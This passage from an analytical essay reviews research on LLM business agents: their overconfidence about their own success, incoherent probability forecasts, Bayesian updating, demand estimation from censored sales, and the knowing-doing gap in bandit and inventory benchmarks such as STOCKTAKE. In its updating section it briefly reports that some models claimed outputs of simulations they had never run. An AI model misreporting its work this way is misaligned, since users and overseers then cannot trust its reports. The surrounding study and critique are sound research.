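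If suspicion made the agent more cautious, its score understates how well it would run a real shop. A model that used the remembered formula to set its prices would get a score that overstates this, since there is no published formula for how real customers behave.

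## How accurate are the beliefs on which agents act?

A model in a choice experiment is given the probabilities, but an agent running a shop has to estimate them itself. If its estimates are wrong, it can make bad decisions even when it follows a sound decision rule.

Suppose a caterer offers a shop a rush order. The shop earns $200 if it delivers on time and pays a $300 penalty if it doesn't.

| Chance of delivering on time | Expected result |
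|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $300 = +$100 |
| 70% | +$50 |
| 60% | $0 |
| 50% | −$50 |

An error in the estimate loses money only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the 60% break-even point. An agent that puts the chance at 80% accepts. If the true chance is 50%, it loses $50 on average each time, even though its choices would pass any consistency test. If the true chance is 70%, the same estimate does no harm, because accepting is still right.

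Errors that average out can also be expensive. If every order has a 50% chance of success and the agent rates half of them at 65% and half at 35%, its estimates are right on average. But it accepts only the orders it overrates, and loses an average of $50 on each.

### Can a model predict its own success?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts of this kind. Each contract was for a Python programming task and paid $1 for correct code but cost $1 for incorrect code. The model read the task, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. The offers came in series of nine, and the model could see the results of its earlier contracts. It could solve half the tasks overall, and the series covered all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would therefore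 break even, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Every model was overconfident. The average stated chance of success was still above 50% on the ninth contract, even though half of the earlier attempts had failed. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed with experience, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts, about half of those offered by the fifth, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

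These models became hardly any better at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. They earned more by declining more tasks. This worked because, although their estimates were too high, they tended to be lower for tasks the models would fail, so declining the tasks with the lowest estimates removed more failures than successes.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances they stated, and that the problem was their inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the threshold of stated chance that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, and the models closely followed these thresholds. This supports the conclusion, but the test was easy to pass because the model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, and because a model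 that accepted every contract would have fitted a threshold perfectly.

A second check could not fail. The researchers worked out a utility function from each model's thresholds and confirmed that it rises with profit. If a model is indifferent at a stated chance p, its next dollar must be worth (1 − p)/p times as much as its last one. This ratio is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the function always rises.

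The same formula casts doubt on the finding that all the models were risk averse. A threshold of 80% would mean that each dollar is worth a quarter of the one before, which is extreme risk aversion for such small sums. A model with a high threshold may instead be compensating for its own inflated probability estimates, or following the prompt, which told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about.

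The overconfidence varies, but it can be very large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. On a contract that earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, such an agent would expect to make 54 cents on average but would lose 56.

Agents don't necessarily judge their chances of success better as they get further into a job. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimates after every step of a longer software task, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, mainly because their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. A business agent that did this would be slow to abandon a failing project. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking agents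 to look for bugs in the work, and a business owner could easily do the same.

All of these tasks involved writing software. The newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in that experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating its chance of success. In the longer tasks, the reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others.

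### Beliefs that contradict each other

Researchers can measure overconfidence only once outcomes are known, but they can check immediately whether a model's probabilities contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched for such contradictions in the answers of 15 models to 365,100 questions about stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets, like the two rain tickets described earlier, that the forecaster considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss.

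The questions covered 100 stock-days, meaning one stock on one date. The model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and gave the probability that the next one would fall in a certain range. There were four basic ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1, and 14 questions covered each range and every combination of them. The model answered each question in a separate session. One set of answers included these:

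| Next day's return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader could buy tickets that pay $1 on each of the first two from the model for $0.7833 in total, and sell it a ticket that pays $1 on the third for $0.8167. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps $0.0334, or about $0.011 for each of the three dollars staked.

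Andrews and Sarkar used an optimisation program to find the largest guaranteed profit in each set of answers. They proved that this profit also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 removes the contradiction, and no smaller adjustment would. Since the true probabilities cannot contradict each other, at least one answer must be off by 0.011 or more.

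The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, then, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers must have been wrong by about 20 percentage points, whatever the true chances were. For GPT-OSS-120B the guaranteed error is only 0.2 points, so its forecasts could have been good or bad.

Accuracy varied much less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

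Most of the questions, about 345,500, went to GPT-OSS-120B, to find out what makes contradictions more or less common.

| Change to the prompt | Contradictions |
|---|---|
| All 14 questions at once | Almost none |
| An event and its opposite together | Fewer |
| Past frequency of each range added | Fewer |
| Company named | More |
| Company named, with a news headline | Many more |
| Forecasting procedure supplied | Many more |
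| Irrelevant note from the user | Usually more, up to about ten times as many |

(The table describes the size of the guaranteed profit, which Andrews and Sarkar use as their measure of contradiction.)

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest effects came from a note in which the user felt optimistic and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Anchoring would explain the second note's effect. If the note pulls a 30% estimate up to 35% and leaves the opposite event at 70%, the two estimates add up to 105%. The tenfold increase started from a very low base, though, and even the worst notes left GPT-OSS-120B far more coherent than Mistral was without any. The problem was not mainly randomness, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were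 identical in all five repetitions.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast between separate and shared sessions for questions about politics, technology and films. When they asked related questions in separate chats, usually more than half of the sets of answers were contradictory. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that starts each day with a fresh context and a file of notes is closer to the case of separate chats. It could avoid many contradictions by making related forecasts together and saving them.

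No trader can bet against a shop's private forecasts, so a contradiction between them matters mostly as a sign that some forecast is wrong. A forecaster can be coherent and still very inaccurate, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studied statistical models whose predictions disagree with what those models expect to predict after seeing more data. These disagreements often changed the models' decisions, but the resulting loss depended mainly on how accurate the predictions were.

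### Updating on evidence

An agent also has to change its beliefs by the right amount when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the amount by weighting each explanation by how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose a new snack is equally likely to be a hit, which sells out on 60% of days, or a flop, which sells out on 20%. After it sells out on the first day, the probability of a hit is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

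After a second sell-out, the probability that the product is a hit is 90%. A hit sells out on 60% of days and other products on 20%, so the chance of selling out on the third day is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. An agent can therefore be nearly sure that it has found a hit but should still expect to have stock left on many days.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models were given the results of up to 100 flips of a possibly biased coin. If all biases are equally likely at first, the chance that the next flip is heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), or 75% after eight heads in ten. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

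In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings by one person, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted the person's rating of another film. The numbers below measure how far their probabilities were from an ideal reasoner's, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible).

| | Type of viewer | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
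| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer but worse at turning that into probabilities for the next rating. Part of this may come from how Samanta and colleagues measured beliefs. They asked the models to "Predict the next flip" rather than give a percentage, and used the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's belief. But a model that correctly concludes that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time. So a probability near 100% could be a sensible answer to the question rather than an exaggerated belief, and the same goes for the ratings.

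Filbry and colleagues avoided this problem in a task where models had to identify an invented protein. They gave the models eight possible classes, the exact probability distributions linking each class to the results of experiments, and up to six results, and asked for the probability of each class. Without reasoning, all five models updated badly, and their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it made almost no errors, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner.

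A harder version had no exact formula, so it required a simulation. Models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and again came close to the ideal. Current agents usually have both reasoning and code, so the arithmetic of updating beliefs should no longer limit them. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best reasoning models choose well from a history of past payoffs.

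But Filbry and colleagues told the models exactly how each protein would produce each result. A shopkeeper has to work out what produced the figures in the sales records, which depend partly on the shopkeeper's own decisions.

### Sales are not demand

A shop's records usually show sales but not unmet demand, as in AutoVend. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out that a shop's past stocking decisions therefore distort the data it uses to make later ones.

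Suppose 10, 20 or 30 customers a day want a sandwich, with equal probability. An agent that stocks 20 sells 10, 20 or 20, an average of 16.7. If it mistakes average sales for average demand and stocks 17 the next month, it sells 14.7 on average, so it cuts the stock to 15, then to 13, 12 and finally 11, where it stays. Average demand is still 20. The agent's arithmetic is correct throughout, and nothing in its records contradicts its estimate, because average sales are always below the stock.

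The simplest solution is to stock 30 for a while and count sales. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) argues that some experimentation of this kind is necessary. It also finds that not seeing lost sales costs about ten times as much as failing to plan ahead, so a manager should focus on estimating lost sales.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) gives a formula for estimating demand for a product from the hours it was out of stock. If a shop sold 9,000 grams of a product that was out of stock for 8 of the shop's 16 opening hours, the formula estimates demand at 9,000 × 16/8 = 18,000 grams. The formula assumes that customers arrive at an even rate. If three-quarters of them had come before the product ran out, actual demand would be 12,000 grams.

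SMB Bench simulates 90 days in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. With the formula in its instructions, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made an average profit of $1,216 in one of the simulated businesses. It lost an average of $5,087 without the formula, but those runs apparently also lacked some general trading advice. Each average comes from 12 runs with widely varying results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nine leading models, all run without the formula, bought less than a fixed buying rule did, and profits tended to be lower in runs with smaller purchases. The agents may have bought less partly because they underestimated demand, although they often stocked less than even their own forecasts called for.

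An agent's prices also distort its sales records. If it charges $2.50 for a cold drink on hot days and sells 60, and charges $2.00 on cool days and sells 40, it could wrongly infer that raising the price increases sales. To learn how customers respond to price, it has to vary the price on days that are otherwise alike. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), an agent running a simulated clothes shop likewise sees demand only through its own sales, which depend on its prices and stock. In 26% of runs, agents lost sales because they restocked too little or too late. The researchers attribute this to how agents used their limited number of actions, so these runs are weak evidence of wrong beliefs.

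Agents can respond quickly when they see demand directly. In one game in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), demand doubled from 100 to 200 units in period 16. In period 17 the model suspected that the change was lasting, and in period 18 it confirmed this and raised its forecast to 220. Incomplete evidence can also be enough to make good choices. In *Business Arena* (2026), a program that used the public clues about demand correctly picked the best country for a type of product 93.3% of the time, while one that ignored them did so 13.3% of the time. Both programs were scripted, so the result doesn't show whether language models would use the clues as well.

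In SMB Bench, agents have the most trouble forming accurate beliefs about their own effect on customers. In some of the simulated quarters, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in the following weeks. Models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in writing in only 69 of 323 such quarters. Claude Opus 5.5 at first attributed the falling orders to a general fall in demand. Grok 4.7 decided not to protect deliveries until it saw evidence that shortfalls reduced orders. It made the same decision in a version of the business where shortfalls had no such effect, and the policy was harmless there. Where shortfalls did reduce orders, the unprotected restaurants' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their normal level, and Grok's notes still listed the effect as unverified on the last day.

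On the second day of one run, Gemini 4 Argon guaranteed full deliveries to two of its six restaurants. By the tenth day, those two were ordering as much as before and the other four had cut their orders by about half, so the model extended the guarantee to all six that morning.

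## Can an agent know the right policy and fail to carry it out?

Gemini 4 Argon acted on its diagnosis of the falling orders the same morning. Other agents write down a correct diagnosis or rule and then do something that doesn't follow from it. This is called the knowing-doing gap. It needs a different remedy from a wrong belief, since better sales data won't help an agent that has already read the situation correctly.

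To measure the gap, researchers first have to establish what the agent knew, and that turns out to be the hard part.

### A row of buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a version of the slot-machine problem. The model sees a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. On each press, it can choose the button that has given the best rewards so far or one it knows less about, much as a shop divides its shelves between proven products and new ones.

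A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), which gives each button a score before every press:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times this button has been pressed. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as n grows. The rule is to press the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so an agent following the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

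The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They did this with 64 sets of buttons and sorted all the presses as follows:

| | Pressed the right button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores pointed to the right button | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Scores pointed to a wrong button | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

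The paper reports the share of correct reasoning as 87% in its main text and 89% in its appendix, while the first row adds up to 90%. By any of these figures, the model's scores pointed to the right button about nine times out of ten. In 64% of those cases it still took the greedy option, the best button it had already tried, and it pressed the right one in only 24%.

These figures make the failure look broader than it was. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is also the best overall, and the researchers count pressing it as correct. A press can therefore count as greedy only while some button is untried. Every greedy press was the same mistake of passing over an untried button, and a model that never tries the purple button repeats it on every press until the end. Scoring the buttons correctly also took little arithmetic, because an untried button automatically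 gets the highest score.

The example that the researchers print shows this. After 11 presses, the scores should have been:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Correct score | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Any other | 0 | none | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Gemma got both finite scores wrong and the infinite ones right. It then wrote that it would explore the other buttons later, declared that green had the highest score, and pressed green. Two lines of its reasoning contradict each other, but its action agrees with the later one, which named green as the best button.

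The mistake persisted, though. The 2026 conference version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports similar results when the researchers also told the model to prioritise untried buttons and that an infinite score always beats a finite one.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They had the models play and adjusted the models' weights to make reasoning that led to high payoffs more likely. Before training, the 2B model tried about 40% of the buttons when it had ten buttons and 50 presses. Training raised this by 12 percentage points and made the model less likely to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history. Adding a reward during training for each untried button it pressed raised the share to 70%.

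Requiring the models to try every button once before choosing freely was much simpler and helped more. With this change, the 27B model came close to the UCB rule without training. This fits the view that untried buttons were most of the problem. A few lines of ordinary software could enforce the same policy in a shop that tests new products.

The paper's evidence that training narrows the knowing-doing gap is weaker than it seems. The researchers measured the gap only in the 27B model and trained only the smaller ones, which had struggled to compute the scores at all. The results for the 9B model also conflict. The main text of the conference version reports that training reduced the model's losses, but an appendix notes that the untrained model did better in the main comparison.

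*PaperGuide* (2026) measured how often correct reasoning led to the correct press in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model choosing among three buttons, before and after training. The original model reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of presses and then chose the right button in 41.6% of those cases. After training that mainly targeted efficient reading of research papers, it reasoned correctly on 16.5% of presses and followed through in 50.3% of those cases. A random press would be right about a third of the time, so neither version followed its own reasoning very reliably. The bigger problem was that both rarely reasoned correctly.

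Other researchers have trained models directly on such decisions. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* repeatedly trains a model on its own low-loss decisions. *When Greedy Wins* compares imitation of an expert with reinforcement learning, and its subtitle reports an "emergent exploitation bias", a tendency to stay with what already looks good. Training for higher payoffs may therefore not be enough to remove this tendency.

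Training a model to reason seems to help in a different kind of task. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that correctly judge that they need an external tool go on to use it. Its measure is the share of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the result was 42.58 percentage points for the conversational version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. The subtraction could hide errors that cancel out, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

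### Twenty-six weeks of imports

Gemma 2 is an old model, and pressing buttons is not much like running a business. In STOCKTAKE, Deb and Krishnan looked for the gap in newer models that managed stock for the electronics importer described earlier. Each week, the agent reads a report, orders up to 100 units and has to write a few sentences explaining the order. Ships normally take three weeks. Six hidden processes can disrupt the business, and the agent sees only their symptoms:

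| Hidden process | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Short surges, seasonal rises or a lasting decline | Sales and a noisy forecast |
| Main supplier | It ships half an order, nothing, or fails for good | Past deliveries and a scorecard that looks one grade too good |
| Freight rates | They rise to about four times the normal level | A price index and a noisy outlook |
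| Port | Congestion or customs checks hold up ships | Waiting time in days |
| Quality | About 6% of units are defective | Inspection results: accept, marginal or reject |
| Suez Canal | It closes | Ship counts, which drop just as far in a false alarm |

The agent can fly in up to 20 units a week, lock in the current freight rate, inspect a delivery, or pay for information about the canal or the supplier.

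The restocking rule at the bottom of the scale ignores all these symptoms. It orders enough each week to bring the total of stock and incoming goods up to a fixed target. Average demand is 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4, and the target has to cover four weeks, three for the ship and one until the next order. A missing unit costs $20 and a spare one costs $1 a week, so the newsvendor rule asks for enough stock to cover demand with a probability of 20/21, or 95%. That corresponds to 1.67 standard deviations:

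20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 = 80 + 13.4 ≈ 93 units

With 30 units in stock and 40 on the way, the rule orders 23.

The reference policy at the top of the scale uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for each hidden process, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest average cost. An agent's skill score is the share of the cost difference between the two policies that it saves. In one of the simulated half-years, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's score was

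(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169 ≈ 0.26

A negative score means the agent spent more than the rule. In July 2026, the researchers ran four models on the same 50 half-years, and a small model checked which problems the written explanations named.

| | Disruptions noticed | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Half-years cheaper than the rule | Noticed bad weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
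| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models noticed most disruptions, usually in the week they began. Yet Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that notices nothing, and they were the quickest to name the problems. (DeepSeek's average is partly the result of some very bad runs. Its median score was 0.15, slightly better than the rule.)

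### Freezing and overpaying

The researchers describe two opposite ways of failing after a correct diagnosis. In the half-year scored above, Claude Sonnet 5 failed by holding back orders. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. Claude saw the trouble coming in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order to wait for better conditions. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It pointed to 104 units in transit, called them four to five weeks of cover, and again ordered nothing by sea. It ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 per week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared.

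In a different half-year, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognized in week 4 that the Suez Canal had closed, then overpaid. Within two weeks it flew in units, locked the freight rate and ordered 80 more units on top of the 117 already in transit. Those 197 units were nearly ten weeks of normal demand and more than twice the rule's target of 93. The canal reopened after two weeks, and DeepSeek correctly recognized that too, but it had already paid for the extra goods and had to store them. Its skill score was −1.45.

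Claude's episode is a less clear example than the researchers suggest. A ship that left in week 22 would have arrived in week 25, the same week the 104 trapped units landed and a week before the simulation ended. Demand was about 30 units a week, so those units were more than enough for the rest of the run, and refusing to order by sea in week 22 probably cost nothing. By then only air freight could have reduced the shortage, so any costly mistake must have come earlier or in how much Claude flew in. Claude also trusted the expected arrival dates, weeks 23 to 25, although the port was holding up ships, which was a forecasting error even if Claude was right about the congestion.

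A model also doesn't always fail in the same way. In the nine half-years when Claude did worse than the rule, it spent more on air freight than its entire excess cost. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so Claude was buying too much protection against problems that existed.

The evidence that GPT-5.4 reacts too little is also doubtful. In 63% of the half-years with quality problems, it named the problems but never ordered an inspection. But an inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units. If 6% of a delivery of 20 units is defective, an inspection rescues 0.84 units on average. Each rescued unit avoids $15 in repairs and at most $20 in unmet demand, so the inspection saves at most about $29. Skipping it was therefore right for a delivery of that size, though not necessarily for a large one. GPT-5.4 also rarely locked the freight rate,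 but locking it after a spike has begun only fixes the high price. GPT-5.4 may have had the best score partly because it often left such tools unused.

### How much had the models understood?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mainly at acting rather than at understanding the situation, but several features of the test make that conclusion less certain.

The share of diagnosed bad weeks that end in a shortage is a poor measure of inaction, as the paper notes, because a severe disruption is both easier to notice and harder to survive. Claude had shortages in 34% of the bad weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, and the other models show the same pattern. Noticing a problem can hardly have caused the shortages. Claude's shortage rate was highest, at 43%, in half-years with long port congestion, but its average skill was also highest there, at 0.70, so many of those shortages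 must have been hard to avoid. A fairer measure would compare a model's shortages with the reference policy's in the same weeks.

Each model also had only one run per half-year, so an individual score could be luck. The difference between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, averaged over dozens of half-years, is probably too large to be luck. Some scores are also unstable because the two reference policies differ by so little. An agent that spends $1,000 more than the rule scores −2 if the policies differ by $500, but −0.5 if they differ by $2,000.

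The noticing rate is a lenient measure, because a model gets credit for a disruption if it mentions the problem in any week while it lasts, or even later. Counted week by week, the models named at least one active problem in 69% to 80% of the weeks that had one. False alarms don't lower the noticing rate either, so a model that suspected trouble every week would notice every disruption immediately but waste money on protection. This may partly explain why the two models that noticed disruptions quickest had the highest costs.

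An agent can name a problem correctly and still not know what to order. Suppose the port has just become congested. In the simulation, congestion has an 85% chance of continuing each week (up to a limit of eight weeks), so the chance that it will last another three weeks, the time a ship needs, is 0.85³ = 61%. If the three-week chance were 10%, a sea order would be a much better bet. The reference policy uses the 85% figure, while the agent is told only that a congested port holds arrivals for a week. Two agents that both write "the port is congested" can therefore expect their goods at very different times.

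The reference policy also simulates 200 futures every week, which the agents could not do because they had no tool for running code. So although STOCKTAKE shows convincingly that stating a correct diagnosis is not enough to keep costs down, it doesn't show that the agents knew the right order and failed to place it.

### Looking inside the model

A model may not write down everything it has worked out, so some researchers try to read its beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict a fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact, but the language model may not use it.

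Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied this method to three open models in games with hidden information, such as a simplified poker. For four of the five hidden facts they tested, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions. A player who acted optimally on the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games. This percentage doesn't measure how many points the models lost.

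In one printed example, the model can pick the better option without predicting its opponent's move. Option B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on that move, while option A earns it 4.2 or 4.4. Yet the game's history shows the model choosing A in at least two of eight rounds. The prompt told the models to reply with a single letter and nothing else, so the result is only weak evidence about an agent that reasons before it acts.

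*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can know the right policy and fail to carry it out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made 3,194 decisions while moving through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to decode the model's beliefs about the current state, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, given the decoded beliefs, between the best move and the one the model chose.

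Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is to the left of the key and a 20% chance that it is above it. Moving towards the key is worth 2 and any other move is worth 0. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and going down has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the model goes down, the gap is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
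| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Probe names the exact position, in new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Inferred values predict the model's move, in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning improves the step from belief to action and not simply the belief. That is plausible, but the last row of the table is a reason for caution. The researchers fitted the values separately for each column, and the values inferred before reasoning predicted the model's moves barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the initial gap between beliefs and moves may therefore be an error in the values rather than in the moves.

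The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model later stated a decision explicitly, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after its preference had settled. The model rarely changed its mind because it had corrected a mistaken belief. In 682 changes of preferred move, the accuracy of its answers about its current state changed only 14 times. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the wall blocked its way. It gave those answers to separate questions, so it may not have considered the wall when it moved.

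### Three explanations

One explanation of the knowing-doing gap is that models' stated reasons don't drive their actions. Okcu and colleagues' other experiments count against a strong version of this. When they replaced the start of the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 60% to 67% and its own original move 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move also changed the choice in most cases, even late in the reasoning when the model strongly preferred another move. Adding a neutral sentence rarely changed it. The written reasoning therefore influenced the action, though the model may have written much of the second half after it had decided. Gemma's choice of the green button was also consistent with the last thing it had written about the scores.

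Weak planning over delays fits the stock experiments better. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a one-day ordering problem. A vendor buys newspapers each morning, and any number of customers from 0 to 300 is equally likely. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $4, the best order is 300 × (4 − 1) / 4 = 225. The models stayed close to the best quantity over 30 rounds, while people's orders varied widely. All three models are much older than those in STOCKTAKE, so working out a quantity is not beyond language models in general. In STOCKTAKE, however, an order arrives weeks later, alongside other orders, and the situation may have changed by then.

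The newspaper problem also supplies the probabilities, so the contrast equally supports the explanation that agents' knowledge is too general to determine how much to order. "The port is congested, so be careful" can justify ordering nothing, ordering early or paying for air freight. In the earlier contract experiment, where the main problem was overconfidence, models wrote down a numerical chance of success and then mostly acted in line with it, because the belief was a number and the choice was yes or no.

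Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving STOCKTAKE's agents the reference policy's probabilities each week. If costs fell to near the reference level, the agents had lacked accurate probabilities. If costs fell only when the agents could also run simulations, the agents had planned poorly. Sobotka and colleagues tried something similar by putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt, and the models did not play consistently better. But those models had to answer without reasoning, so the experiment is worth repeating with current agents.

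(A fourth proposal applies to fewer tasks. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models have trouble choosing at random even when they know the right probabilities. This would matter for an agent that varies its prices randomly to learn about demand. It can't explain Gemma's mistakes, since UCB involves no randomness.)

Some business failures don't involve forecasting or estimating probabilities. In AutoVend, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left vending machines empty. The agent running Anthropic's office shop agreed to end staff discounts, then brought them back. It may have failed to carry out a policy it knew to be right, or it may have been pursuing something other than profit.

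## What is a business agent supposed to maximise?

What a business agent should maximise depends on its instructions, and researchers have given models very different ones. For example, an agent that brings back a discount it had agreed to end has made a mistake if its job is to earn as much as possible, but it may have made a reasonable choice if its job includes keeping customers happy.

### What the models were told

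| | Budget experiment | AutoVend | Anthropic's office shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Find "solutions that you like most" | "Maximize net assets at the end of the run" | "generate profits" |
| Definition of success | None | Cash plus the cost price of all unexpired stock | None |
| End date | After 25 rounds | After 180 days | None in the published excerpt |
| If the money runs out | Cannot happen | The business continues and pays no interest | Bankruptcy |
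| Customers | None | Simulated buyers with no memory of past prices | Anthropic staff, who could argue |

Chen and colleagues left the goal to the model, so any consistent preferences pass their test. Shi and colleagues set the goal themselves. They defined net assets and told their agents that only selling above cost increases them, while rent, labour, a daily fee, fines and spoiled stock reduce them. An agent also loses 1,000 yuan for each expired snack it sells, which gives it a financial reason to protect customers.

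An exact goal can still be the wrong one. For example, Kimi K3 placed a late order for 80 more units of a snack that was not selling. The official measure counted units unexpired on day 180 at full cost, so by that measure the order wasted only about 20 yuan in rent, but a real owner would have been left with unwanted snacks.

AutoVend's goal also works only because its world is simple. Customers respond to current prices and ignore past ones, so goodwill has no value, and an agent can double its prices for a week without permanently losing customers.

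Most people would accept the prompt for Anthropic's office shop as a job description, but it leaves open several questions that affect what the agent should do:

- How long will the shop stay open? Winning a loyal customer takes time to pay off.
- How much risk is acceptable? An agent with $500 knows that it mustn't lose everything, but not whether it may stake $400 on a batch of metal cubes.
- What is goodwill worth? A refund costs money today and may or may not bring the customer back.
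- Is it fair to charge whatever someone will pay? The person who offered $100 for the soft drinks may not have known the online price.
- Whose wishes count when the owner and a customer disagree?

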